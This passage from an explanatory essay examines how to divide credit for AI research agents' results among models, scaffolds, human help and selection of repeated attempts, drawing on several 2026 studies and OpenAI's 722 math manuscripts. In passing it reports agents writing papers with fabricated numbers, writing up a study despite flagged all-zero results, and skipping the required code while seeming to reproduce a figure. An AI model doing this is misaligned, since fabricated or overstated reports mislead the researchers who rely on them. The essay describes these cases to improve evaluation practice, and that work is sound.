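If a stronger model and a new scaffold together raise an agent's success rate from 5% to 60%, the model's share of the 55-point gain can correctly be calculated as either 25 or 45 points, depending on which change is made first. Swapping in the model first raises success to 30%, so the model gets 25 points and the scaffold gets the other 30. Changing the scaffold first raises success to only 15%, so the scaffold gets 10 points and the model gets 45.

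They differ because of 20 points that neither change produces alone. The stronger model by itself adds 25 points and the tailored scaffold by itself adds 10, but together they add 55. Each order gives the extra 20 points to whichever change comes last. Averaging the two orders divides them equally:

model = ½ [(30 − 5) + (60 − 15)] = 35 points

scaffold = ½ [(15 − 5) + (60 − 30)] = 20 points

This average is called the Shapley value, after the economist Lloyd Shapley. It can handle more components, but the amount of work grows quickly. If we add human help as a third component, we must measure success rates for all eight combinations and average over six orders.

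Dividing the 20 points equally is a convention. No measurement could show that half of them belong to the model, because they appear only when both changes are present. The size of this overlap also depends on the scale. In percentage points, the tailored scaffold helps the stronger model three times as much as the weaker one. As a ratio, it helps the weaker model more, because it triples the weaker model's success rate and only doubles the stronger model's. The scaffold multiplies the odds of success (successes per failure) by about 3.4 for the weaker model and 3.5 for the stronger one, so on that scale the overlap almost disappears.

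For most decisions, one of the original differences is more useful than the average. A lab with only the plain scaffold can expect to gain 25 points from the stronger model, while a lab that already has the tailored scaffold can expect to gain 45. A team should therefore publish all four rates. If it has only two and changed both the model and the scaffold between them, as happened with the second scaffold in the shadow evaluations, it cannot separate the two effects.

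### What a share of variance means

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment of this type, with more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific domains. The tasks ranged from simulating molecules to identifying unknown ions in a solution. The team combined three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B) with two general-purpose scaffolds. In one, called ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool requests as a single stream of text. In the other, it makes its tool requests in a structured format that the provider's software reads. According to the paper's summary, the base model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance and the scaffold for 1.5%.

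Variance measures how widely results are spread around their average. To divide it among the components, the team first estimated each model's knowledge and reasoning ability in each domain from separate sets of questions. It then fitted a statistical model that predicts the odds of success from these abilities, the scaffold, the task and how detailed the tool descriptions were. A component's share is the part of the predicted spread that comes from it. "Explained" variance leaves out whatever the statistical model can't predict, including luck in individual runs. Reasoning ability alone accounts for the 41.4%, and adding knowledge brings the language model's share to 45.2%. Most of the rest comes from some tasks being harder than others.

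These shares depend heavily on what the researchers chose to compare. In the invented table above, the model accounts for 71% of the variance, the scaffold for 23% and their overlap for 6%. If the weaker model were replaced with one nearly as good as the stronger, succeeding 25% of the time with the plain scaffold and 55% with the tailored one, the model's share would fall to 3% and the scaffold's would rise to 97%, even though the stronger model and both scaffolds stayed the same.

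The three real models' scores differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.73 out of 1 on working out hidden electrical circuits with either scaffold, and GPT-4o scored zero with both. The scaffolds differed mainly in how the model had to phrase its requests, and neither had a critic, subagents or any know-how about the tasks. The 1.5% is therefore good evidence that this difference in format mattered little on average, but it doesn't show how much a scaffold like ProofCouncil adds.

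The average also hides some very large effects. On a task that involves placing a molecule on a crystal surface, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0 with ReAct and a perfect 1 with structured requests. An evaluator who had tried only ReAct would have concluded that the model couldn't do the task. Claude tended to do better with ReAct when identifying molecules and ions. On the easier molecules, for example, it scored 0.42 with ReAct and 0.25 with structured requests. These opposite effects partly cancel out when one number represents the scaffold's effect for every model. Ríos-García and colleagues compared eight versions of their statistical model, but none allowed the scaffold's effect to vary by language model.

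The eight versions show that the result doesn't depend on one statistical choice. The language model's share ranged from 31% to 46%, and the scaffold never accounted for more than 4%. The team acknowledges that the division is "not uniquely determined." It also concludes that better scaffolds alone can't fix how agents reason, which is a lot to infer from two simple scaffolds and models released in 2024 and 2025.

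An experiment can also be designed so that any variation in scores is attributed to the scaffold. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold of the same name that takes a research idea through 23 stages to a finished paper. The paper compares it with two other research scaffolds on 25 machine-learning topics, using GPT-5.3-codex in all three. With no human help, AutoResearchClaw scored 0.60 out of 1, and the others scored 0.51 and 0.42. The model accounts for none of this variation because it was held constant.

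### Taking a scaffold apart

A simple way to test a whole scaffold is to compare it with its main model working alone. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) does this for the nine First Proof problems on which its scaffold returned an answer. A single query to GPT-5.5 Pro solved four of them, and the full scaffold solved six.

The scaffold cost about $350 per problem and the single query about $12, so the same money would have bought about 29 queries. Some of those might have solved the two extra problems, but someone would have had to pick out the correct proofs. ProofCouncil automates that step by having a second copy of the model criticize each draft. The two-problem gap therefore combines the effects of more computing, the criticism, and ideas from the other companies' models that ProofCouncil consults. Some of the gap may also be luck, because each problem was run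 only once.

In the logs for one problem, a critic that remembered the earlier drafts accepted an incomplete proof at seven points, and each time a fresh critic without that memory rejected it. On another problem, the critic rejected every draft, including one that the human referees later passed. This suggests that the fresh critic was useful, but Schmitt and colleagues did not re-run the problems without it, so nobody knows how often the proof-writing model would have caught the gaps itself.

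Liu and colleagues did remove parts of their scaffold. One part is a debate, in which three agents with different roles criticize the hypotheses and later the results. Another is a repair loop that diagnoses failed experiments and tries again. The team ran each version three times on each of ten topics, without human help, and kept the best paper. This gives a real two-by-two table:

| | With repair loop | Without repair loop |
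|---|---|---|
| With debate | 10 papers finished, mean score 5.62 out of 10 | 6 finished, 4.83 |
| Without debate | 10 finished, 4.25 | 4 finished, 3.47 |

With the repair loop in place, removing the debate doesn't change the number of finished papers. Without the loop, removing it reduces the number by two. Whether the debate or the loop gets credit for those two papers depends on which is removed first, as in the invented example. Removing the debate lowers the scores by almost the same amount in both columns (1.37 and 1.36). Liu and colleagues' claim that the parts have more effect together than the sum of their separate effects is therefore true of the number of finished papers but not of the scores. The scores are also hard to compare, because they cover only finished papers, and the topics that can be finished without repairs are probably the easier ones.

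An ablation can mislead if the measure of success is poor. AutoResearchClaw has a safeguard that checks every number in a paper against the experiment's records. When the team removed it, the number of papers that scored high enough for acceptance rose from three to five. By that measure the safeguard looked harmful, but when the team read the five papers, they found that three contained numbers that no experiment had produced.

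### Isolating research judgment

The agents in the shadow evaluations were good at engineering and poor at judgment, but an overall grade mixes the two. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates them by holding everything except judgment constant. The model under test acts as the "Researcher," which decides what experiments to run and what to conclude from them but never writes experiment code. The "Coder," always Claude Opus 4.8, implements each experiment and reports the results. Human experts also took the Researcher role, with the same Coder and budgets, and the Coder had no information about whether it was working for a person or a model.

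The split works only if the Coder doesn't make research decisions, so before each description reaches the Coder, another model checks that it is specific enough to carry out without them. A second monitor reviews the reports that go back to the Researcher.

There are eight tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model or making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details private so that future models can't train on them. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip widely used for AI. The team recruited 24 experts, had at least two attempt each task, and used the best attempt as the human baseline. It then calculated:

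compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed to reach a score / computing time the model needed to reach the same score

If the expert reaches a score after 40 hours and the model reaches it in 20, the multiplier is 2. The comparison uses the final score of whichever did worse, because both reached it. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks, and leaving that task out for everyone barely changes the result. The baseline is demanding because it uses the best human attempt on each task, while the model's figure averages six runs.

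This is strong evidence that the model itself can direct experiments well on problems like these, since neither a clever operator nor better coding can explain its lead over people who used the same Coder. But the number holds only for this Coder, computing budget and set of tasks. For example, a better Coder might help a Researcher with ambitious ideas more than a cautious one.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether splitting the work between two agents distorts the result. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs as a single agent, its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it worked through a separate Coder. Even with 48 single-agent runs, the split could still plausibly lower the multiplier by about 30% or raise it by about 65%.

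The tasks themselves contain human help, because somebody had to decide what to measure for the scoring function that shows the Researcher how well it is doing. On four tasks, the team withheld the scores and didn't reveal how it would calculate them. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, the drops are not statistically significant, and the experts in the baseline could see their scores. The drops still suggest that a clear measure of progress can help as much as doubling the computing budget.

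In a further experiment, the team modified Opus 5.0's scaffold so that the agent had to keep thinking while experiments ran instead of sitting idle. The modified agent was about 1.4 times as efficient as before, though the confidence interval, from 0.86 to 2.18, includes no improvement. It was no longer measurably worse than the newer Opus 5.5, but it cost 53% more to run than the ordinary version. If the effect is real, a small change to the scaffold made up for much of the difference between two generations of models, which would be hard to guess from a share of 1.5%.

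TasteVal doesn't test how well a model chooses a problem. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) tried to test this in political science. They report that the newest models designed better studies than a leading researcher had published but mostly failed to choose better questions. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark instead measures whether models prefer the same research proposals as experienced AI safety researchers. Those researchers can be wrong about which ideas will work, and Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers only 77% of the time.

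### Varying the human help

The same approach works for human help if someone can give it in controlled amounts. Liu and colleagues ran AutoResearchClaw on ten topics in each of seven modes, which differ in when an expert steps in. A paper counted as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10.

| Mode | When the expert steps in | Valid papers | Mean score of valid papers | Accepted, out of 10 topics |
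|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Never | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Pre-Experiment | Choice of literature, hypotheses, experiment design | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | Analysis of results, draft, final quality check | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| CoPilot | All six of the above | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Gate-Only | Choice of literature, experiment design, final quality check | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| Thorough | Eight points between phases | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
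| Step-by-Step | All 23 stages, mostly just to approve | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

Liu and colleagues report acceptance as a percentage of valid papers, which gives CoPilot 87.5%. The last column counts a topic without a valid paper as a failure, because a user who gets no paper hasn't been helped.

The first four modes form another two-by-two comparison. Early help alone raises the mean score by 0.25 and late help alone by 1.05, but the two together raise it by 3.24, so crediting each message with its separate effect would leave most of the improvement unexplained. A plausible explanation is that early advice can turn an impossible experiment into a feasible one, but the agent may then overstate the results. Late advice can correct the claims but can't supply missing evidence.

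The team's most detailed case shows how much content the help could contain. The agent was working on cross-validation, a family of methods for estimating how well a model will do on new data. Without help, it compared eight methods, got zero for all of them, and wrote a paper anyway, even though an automatic check had flagged the problem. In CoPilot mode, the expert told it to verify that the methods gave different results, that the slowest one fit in the time available, and that the paper claimed nothing the logs didn't support. The agent then produced a usable comparison, and its score rose from 4 to 8. The expert helped by naming the right checks, which is the kind of steering Schwartz had to provide in his physics project.

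The team scripted the expert's messages instead of having an expert take part live, and varied which stages received them. A script can give every mode exactly the same advice at a given stage. However, it can't react to surprises as a real supervisor would, and it may contain hindsight if someone wrote it after watching the agent fail. The experiment therefore shows what these messages did for this agent, but not how much a typical researcher would add by supervising it.

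The ranking of the modes is also less certain than it looks. Liu and colleagues conclude that a few well-placed interventions work better than constant supervision, and suggest that needless approvals add noise. But Step-by-Step covers all six CoPilot stages, so if the advice at those stages was the same, the approvals alone would have to account for the two-point loss. The loss could also be due to chance, since each mode ran only once per topic. In the separate test of the scaffold's parts, where the team kept the best of three runs, Full-Auto scored 5.62 instead of 4.03. That difference is larger than the gap between Full-Auto and most of the supervised modes.

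Two problems with the reporting add to the doubt. The paper's table lists 6 interventions for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step, while the text gives 19 and 29. In the cross-validation case, the score came from the scaffold's own quality check, one of the stages where the CoPilot expert steps in. Scores from independent graders would have been more convincing.

The experiment also has no mode in which the agent receives an empty message at the same six points, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the advice and how much came from making the agent stop and look again.

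### Replaying one message

To measure what a single message contributed, an evaluator can restart the agent from its state just before the message arrived and try different replies:

1. Restore everything the agent had at that moment, including its conversation, files, running programs and remaining budget.
2. Restart it many times with the real message, many times with a neutral "continue" and many times with no message.
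3. Give every restart the same time, money and later replies.
4. Have someone who doesn't know which reply the agent received judge the results by a rule written in advance.

Comparing the real message with "continue" measures what the message's content added. Comparing "continue" with sending nothing measures the effect of urging the agent on, which can matter because even "continue" implies that the work isn't finished. If the agent had stopped to wait for a reply, sending nothing means grading whatever it had produced by then.

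Suppose that an evaluator does this for the ecologist's question about hours, with 40 restarts for each reply:

| Reply | Restarts in which the agent compares the hours |
|---|---|
| The real question | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| "continue" | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| None | 4 of 40 (10%) |

Her question made the agent find the explanation more often than a simple nudge did, by 65 percentage points (margin of error about 16). So the agent could find the explanation without her but usually didn't. The nudge seems to have added another 15 points, but the margin is again about 16, so it may have had no effect.

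Some messages need a further comparison. For the ecologist's earlier question, "are you sure about the counts?", the evaluator could add restarts that ask "are you sure about the maps?" instead. If the agent finds the double counting as often with either question, any request to check would have worked, and asking about the counts in particular contributed little.

Ríos-García and colleagues used replay in this way, but they inserted pieces of earlier runs instead of human messages. They chose tasks that an agent solved between 20% and 80% of the time, which left room for the success rate to rise or fall. They started new runs with either the first one or two steps of an earlier run already done, or all but the last one or two. Some of these steps came from successful runs and some from failed ones, and ordinary runs served as a baseline. The software re-ran every tool call instead of pasting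 in the old results, so the agent's files and instruments matched its conversation. Each condition had 15 trials.

When the task was to build a standard machine-learning pipeline, one or two steps from a successful run were enough for the agents to beat the baseline. When it was to identify molecules or ions, they improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. Receiving nearly all the steps of a failed run cut their success rate to 12% or less.

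Replaying a human message measures what it added to everything that came before it, including previous human help. If the agent was deep into a mistaken line of reasoning, a message that pulls it out will look decisive, although the agent might have succeeded without help if restarted from an earlier point. A message can also seem to matter little because earlier help had already brought the agent so close to the answer that almost any reply would do.

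Removing one message at a time can also miss help the human gave twice. If the ecologist had asked about hours in two separate messages, deleting either would change little, because the agent would still read the other. Only a replay without both would show what she contributed. Her later messages are also a problem, because they responded to what the agent did in the original run and may make no sense in a new one. The simplest solution is to send only "continue" after the restart, which measures the message's effect when no further advice follows.

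Some runs can't go back to an earlier state. A web page may have changed, an experiment may have used up its sample, or the provider may have withdrawn the model. An operator who expects a dispute over credit should save the agent's full state before sending each substantial message, since the log may not be enough to rebuild that state.

### How many repeats, and what they cost

Two restarts from the same state can end differently because models choose their words partly at random. Operators can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but if it wasn't low in the original run, the replays will test a slightly different agent. The experiments also involve chance. To measure this, Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 machine-learning experiments nine times each with new random starting values. They estimated that even a perfect forecaster could not have predicted the scores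 exactly.

The number of repeats needed depends mainly on the size of the effect. If the true success rates with two different replies are p₁ and p₂, an evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level needs about this many runs for each reply:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Success rates to tell apart | Runs needed for each |
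|---|---|
| 30% and 60% | about 40 |
| 5% and 15% | about 140 |
| 50% and 60% | about 385 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. With 15 trials per condition, the replay experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 45 points or more on a single task, so the team was right to look at whole groups of tasks. AutoResearchClaw had seven papers accepted in CoPilot mode and five in Gate-Only mode. If those results reflected the true acceptance rates, telling the two modes apart would take about 90 runs of each. Telling CoPilot apart from full autonomy would take about a dozen of each.

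Whether to repeat the same task or add new ones depends on the question. Jaffe and Sherburn found that most of the uncertainty in their multipliers came from differences between tasks, so new tasks would reduce it more than extra runs on the old ones. Someone who only wants to know whether one message rescued one project can use all the runs to test that message.

A comparison of three replies with 40 runs each takes 120 runs. These would cost $360 to $1,800 at AutoResearchClaw's $3 to $15 per run, about $34,000 at the $282 that an average Opus 5.5 run cost in TasteVal, and up to $360,000 with the $3,000 budgets of the shadow evaluations. Replays from a late point cost less because the agent has less left to do. For open-ended research, finding experts to read 120 papers may be a bigger problem than the cost.

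An evaluator can avoid most of these runs by starting with five restarts per reply. If the agent succeeds all five times with the real message and never with "continue," a difference that large would occur by chance less than 1 time in 100, and there is little need for more runs. The evaluator should decide beforehand when to stop, because someone who keeps adding runs until the difference looks significant will eventually get a significant result by luck.

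It also helps to choose an outcome that appears soon after the message. In the owl run, each restart can end as soon as the agent either compares the hours or finishes its next analysis, and a short program can check which happened. This shows whether the ecologist's question gave the agent the idea, but not whether the idea led to a better paper. Learning that requires letting at least some of the runs finish and having an expert read the papers.

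## Accounting for repeated attempts and human selection

In the invented replays, the owl agent compared the hours in 90% of restarts after the ecologist's question, but in only 25% after a bare "continue." Suppose she instead restarts the agent eight times, sends only "continue" each time, and keeps the run whose explanation convinces her. The chance that at least one of the eight runs compares the hours is also 90%. Anyone classifying her messages would find only nudges, but if she can recognize the right explanation, choosing among runs contributes as much to the result as suggesting the explanation would have.

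Some mathematicians openly describe their part in repeated attempts and selection. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (Acuaviva and Acuaviva, 2026) presents five new results in Banach space theory, a branch of mathematical analysis, with proofs that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and OpenAI's Codex agents essentially generated. The proof ideas came from the models, and no mathematician supplied the next lemma. However, the two researchers could return to a problem and let partial outputs inform later attempts. They also decided which outputs to promote and checked them, and picking out the proofs worth publishing required knowledge of the field.

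### At least one success in n attempts

Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the chances of the others, we can multiply these probabilities. All n attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and in every other case there is at least one success:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

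If an agent has a 5% chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt, it has about a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64) and about a 95% chance in 59. Someone who sees only the successful proof can't tell whether the agent nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

A research paper usually gets a score instead of a pass or fail, but picking the best of several has a similar effect. If the scores of repeated runs follow a bell curve, the best of three averages 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten averages 1.54. This may partly explain why AutoResearchClaw's unaided papers scored higher when Liu and colleagues kept the best of three runs.

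### "That is wrong, try again"

An operator can filter answers in the same way within one conversation. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of giving the right answer on each try, and the operator, who can recognize it, replies "that is wrong, try again" to each wrong answer. The chance of getting the right answer within ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, compared with 10% if the agent had to submit its first answer. The 55-point increase depends on the operator's judgment, even though she says nothing about the subject itself.

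They also depend on how good that judgment is. Suppose she recognizes every right answer but accepts one wrong answer in ten. Each try then has a 10% chance of ending the conversation with a right answer and a 9% chance (0.9 × 0.1) of ending it with a wrong one. After up to ten tries, she has the right answer 46% of the time, a wrong answer 42% of the time and no answer 12% of the time. If she accepted answers at random, only 10% of the ones she accepted would be right, however many tries she allowed. A novice who copies an expert's messages word for word may get much worse results, because the expert knew when to send them.

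Telling the agent "That is wrong" also gives it information, and on a yes-or-no question it reveals the answer. If there are ten possible answers and the agent never repeats one, it will find the right one within ten tries. These messages therefore belong with the nudges that add content, even though their wording is always the same.

One remedy is to grade the first answer the agent submits as final and report later answers separately. An operator who wants the agent to check its work can send the same request after every answer, right or wrong. The agent then can't tell from the request whether its answer was correct, so any improvement comes from its own checking.

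### When attempts fail together

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. In practice, some problems are much easier for an agent than others, and an average success rate hides this. In all three cases below, an agent succeeds in 5% of single attempts:

| How the chance of success varies | Problems solved in one attempt | Problems solved within twenty |
|---|---|---|
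| 5% on every problem | 5% | 64% |
| 10% on half of the problems, zero on the rest | 5% | 44% |
| 100% on one problem in twenty, zero on the rest | 5% | 5% |

When attempts on each problem are independent, an agent with this average can reach at most 64%, and it will reach less if the problems vary in difficulty. Difficulty can vary widely in practice. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all four attempts at one of the open Erdős conjectures and in one of three attempts at another.

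Attempts at the same problem can also share a fault, such as a missing tool or a misread question. Retries within one conversation are especially likely to share one, because the agent sees its earlier work and may keep repairing it. Schmitt and colleagues found that ProofCouncil often got stuck repeatedly patching one flaw in a proof without getting closer to a complete solution. They suggest running separate attempts in parallel so that the scaffold explores different strategies, although this would cost much more.

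Earlier attempts can also help, for instance by letting the agent rule out an approach. Retries in a conversation may therefore do better or worse than the formula predicts. An evaluator who wants to know what twenty attempts achieve should run twenty attempts at each of several problems and count the problems solved, instead of calculating the figure from the average success rate.

### Filters inside the system

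A scaffold can also choose among attempts without human help. In mathematics, it can use Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Suppose a system makes twenty attempts, runs each through Lean, and returns one that passes. If the attempts are independent and each has a 5% chance of passing, the system's own success rate with twenty attempts is 64%, since no person had to identify the correct proof.

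Selection among repeated attempts counts as the system's own ability if it runs without a person, doesn't depend on already knowing the answer, and will be available for the next problem. A software test that any user would have meets this standard, but a hidden answer key doesn't, because nobody has one for an open question. Letting an agent resubmit until its answer matches the key is the same as having an operator who knows the answer tell it to try again.

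Even with a proof checker, people may contribute to the result. Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone has to check that the statement matches the original problem. Lean also can't determine which of a thousand theorems deserves a mathematician's attention. If people choose the interesting ones, the system gets credit for the proofs but not for the selection.

An AI critic is also a filter inside the system, but a less reliable one. ProofCouncil counts a problem as solved only if the agent that wrote the proof marks it as ready and a fresh critic accepts it. No person picks the proof, so its First Proof score needs no discount for human selection. However, on one of the ten problems, the critic accepted a wrong solution that relied on a technical claim the cited papers did not prove. Schmitt and colleagues later gave the solution to GPT-5.5 Pro, the model behind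 the critic, which recommended only minor revisions. It identified the gap as substantial only after it was given a human solution. A second review by the same model may therefore repeat the first mistake.

### 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions to or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, says in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model mostly worked from a single prompt, and Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most results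 came from one prompt to one agent.

So the release has some result for 9.3% of the problems attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases for another 27%. That makes about 234 claimed full solutions, or 5.9% of the problems attempted.

The number of manuscripts, 722, is a poor measure of success because many of them address the same problem or build on one another. OpenAI withdrew three the day after the release because of a single sign error, which, according to Retraction Watch, invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. The proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers, the question of whether an algorithm can determine if an equation has a solution in fractions, also relies on two other new results from the release.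 Counting each manuscript as an independent success would therefore overstate the evidence of capability, and counting the three withdrawals as independent failures would overstate the evidence against it.

By 10 October, OpenAI had also repaired 14 other proofs. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal for work at the frontier of mathematics. They found that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. In November, the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) put the share at about 45% of the papers. Lean has checked these proofs for errors, but someone still has to compare the formal statements with the original problems, which nobody had done when Leech and colleagues wrote. This is easy for some results. For example, the formal statement of a major step toward the Riemann hypothesis is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the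 zeta function, so there is little room for a mismatch.

The 4,000 figure also allows a better estimate of the cost per result. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to $100 to $1,000. But the model attempted about 11 problems for every one that gave a result. If a failure cost as much as a success, each result cost about $1,100 to $11,000 with failures included. Failures may have cost more, if the model kept going until it ran out of time, or less, if it stopped early.

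An operator can send the same prompt many times, so a single prompt doesn't necessarily mean a single attempt. If the model had one attempt at each of the 4,000 problems, its success rate per attempt was 9.3%. If it had ten independent attempts per problem and all problems were equally hard, a rate of about 1% would produce the same 372 results. The next day, the commentator Gary Marcus objected in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026) that outsiders knew nothing about the failure rate or about whether the process was iterative. His claim about the failure rate goes too far, given the figure of 4,000 problems, but his question about the process is a good one. OpenAI released the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

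At least one result also needs a separate account. OpenAI says the step toward the Riemann hypothesis did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it needed far more than three hours of computing. The average cost and overall success rate are therefore poor guides to how hard it was to get the release's most famous result.

The success rate also depends on who picked the problems. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. In September, theHigherGeometer (2026), who posts on a social network for mathematicians, passed on an unconfirmed rumor that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get an earlier set of ten solutions, which would be 2%. These rates could differ because the models improved or the problems differed in difficulty. Using a list that the developer didn't choose avoids some of this uncertainty.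 The October release contains apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 problems on a list that AI models had ranked as the most important in mathematics. That is 18% of the list, even if OpenAI never tried some of the other problems. The lower overall rate therefore doesn't mean that the model succeeded only on obscure questions.

The most useful missing number may be how many problems the model claimed to have solved. If it claimed 400 and almost all of the solutions held up, a mathematician could largely trust its claims of success. If it claimed 2,000 and OpenAI's staff or a proof checker rejected most of them, the mathematician would need a filter as good as OpenAI's. Both cases could produce the same 372 results, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how the company selected them.

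### Following every problem to its end

ProofCouncil's trials before First Proof show what a fuller account looks like. Schmitt and colleagues collected 30 open problems from researchers, mostly at ETH Zurich, ran the scaffold on each, and asked the people who had posed them to judge the output. From the results we can trace where problems dropped out:

| Stage | Problems left | What dropped out |
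|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 30 | |
| Reviewed by the researcher | 21 | 9 with no response yet |
| Addressed the intended problem | 19 | 2 that solved an easier version |
| Made useful progress | 15 | 4 with no apparent errors but little progress |
| Possibly complete | 7 | 8 partial solutions |
| Confirmed complete | 5 | 2 awaiting verification |

The confirmed success rate is 24% of reviewed problems, or 17% of all attempted problems. If every unreviewed or unverified output were a complete solution, the rate would be 53%. The nine missing reviews could therefore change the rate more than the choice of denominator does. At the recorded average of $213 per attempted problem, each confirmed solution cost about $1,280.

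Reviewers found no false proofs among the outputs that claimed to solve the stated problem. But correctness isn't enough, because two outputs gave valid proofs of an easier version. ProofCouncil's critic was unlikely to catch this because it reads the problem the same way as the agent that writes the proof. The researchers who had posed the problems noticed the difference.

The 17% is also an average over slightly different systems, because the team fixed bugs and changed prompts between batches and raised the limit on rounds of revision from 10 to 200 for the last batch. Three problems in an earlier batch ran into technical errors. Schmitt and colleagues report these details, so readers can decide whether to count those three as failures of the agent.

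### Accepted papers

Attempts are harder to count when a developer uses peer review as the test. Sakana AI's AI Scientist-v2 is a system that proposes, runs and writes up machine-learning studies. In 2025, it produced three manuscripts for a workshop at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Reviewers judged them without knowing who had written them. According to Kirgis and colleagues, one scored above the acceptance threshold, and the system's creators withdrew it by prior agreement.

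The acceptance of one of the three submissions was an early sign that an automated system could write a paper that passes workshop review, but it gave very little evidence of how often the system could do so. With one success in three, the 95% confidence interval for the acceptance rate runs from about 1% to 91%. To judge how reliable the system was, a reader would also need to know how many ideas and drafts it had produced and who chose the three that were submitted.

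An acceptance means much less if we don't know how many papers were submitted. Suppose a weak paper has a 20% chance of getting in because reviewers are inconsistent. A developer who submits ten such papers has an 89% chance of at least one acceptance, assuming the decisions are independent. The NeurIPS experiment with two committees showed how inconsistent reviewers can be. Kirgis and colleagues point out that generating another paper costs little.

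People can also help a paper through review. Intology's research system Zochi had a paper accepted at ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology, but humans helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and reply to the reviewers. The acceptance therefore reflects both the system's research and those people's judgment about what would persuade reviewers.

### What to report

Epoch AI, a research organization, fixes the number of attempts in advance when it tests models on its collection of open mathematics problems. Its *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes four runs per problem, each with a budget of one million tokens. If an automatic verifier accepts a solution, Epoch AI notes this on the problem's page, but it adds the solution to its headline chart only after a mathematician has confirmed it.

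Other evaluators can make their results equally easy to interpret by reporting five things:

- **Attempts:** the number of tasks, how the team chose them, and every run on each one, including crashes and pilots. "Some attempts," the wording in OpenAI's account of its First Proof entry, is too vague.
- **Stopping rule:** what ended each run and the series as a whole.
- **Cost:** the total for all attempts, divided by the number of successes. This should include the hours experts spent reading failed outputs, which can cost more than the computing.
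- **Who selected:** whether a person, an AI critic or a proof checker chose the result, what they knew about the answer, and how many outputs they rejected.
- **The fate of the rest:** how many outputs were wrong, answered a different question, repeated known work, or never got a reader. An unread proof is not a failure, and counting it as one can make an agent look worse than it is.

A developer who can't publish the failed outputs, perhaps because they contain other people's unpublished ideas, can still publish these counts. Schmitt and colleagues published the counts but withheld the solutions, which belong to the researchers who posed the problems.

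## What a transcript can and cannot show about who did the work

The number of attempts a result took doesn't show where its ideas came from. To find that out, someone has to read the transcript of the successful run, usually starting from the finished result and working backwards.

A complete transcript shows whether an idea first appeared in an operator's message, a page the agent opened or the agent's own text. It also shows whether an experiment ran, because a real experiment leaves a command and its output. Kirgis and colleagues mention an agent that was supposed to reproduce a figure from a scientific paper by running the paper's code, but read text files instead. Someone who saw only the answer would have credited the agent with computational work it never did.

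Transcripts also show initiative that isn't visible in the result. Partway through the long wait for Apple to approve the iPhone app, the agent handed the status checks to subagents and switched to shorter memory files, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. Kapoor and colleagues could tell from the logs that nobody had prompted the change.

### Tracing one idea to its source

Suppose that in another version of the owl run, the ecologist sends only "continue" and the agent finds the explanation anyway. These are the relevant steps in the transcript:

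| Step | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator's prompt | The gap looks worse near the river |
| 2 | Volunteers' spreadsheet | The start time of every visit |
| 349 | Subagent's web search | "why do recorders detect fewer owls than observers" |
| 352 | Web page | Owls call most just after sunset, so surveys should match for time of night |
| 358 | Subagent's summary | "Calling varies through the night" |
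| 366 | Main agent's reasoning text | "Maybe the volunteers come at a good time" |
| 371 | Agent's script | Keeps only owls counted during hours that both methods cover |
| 412 | Final report | Most of the gap comes from comparing different hours |

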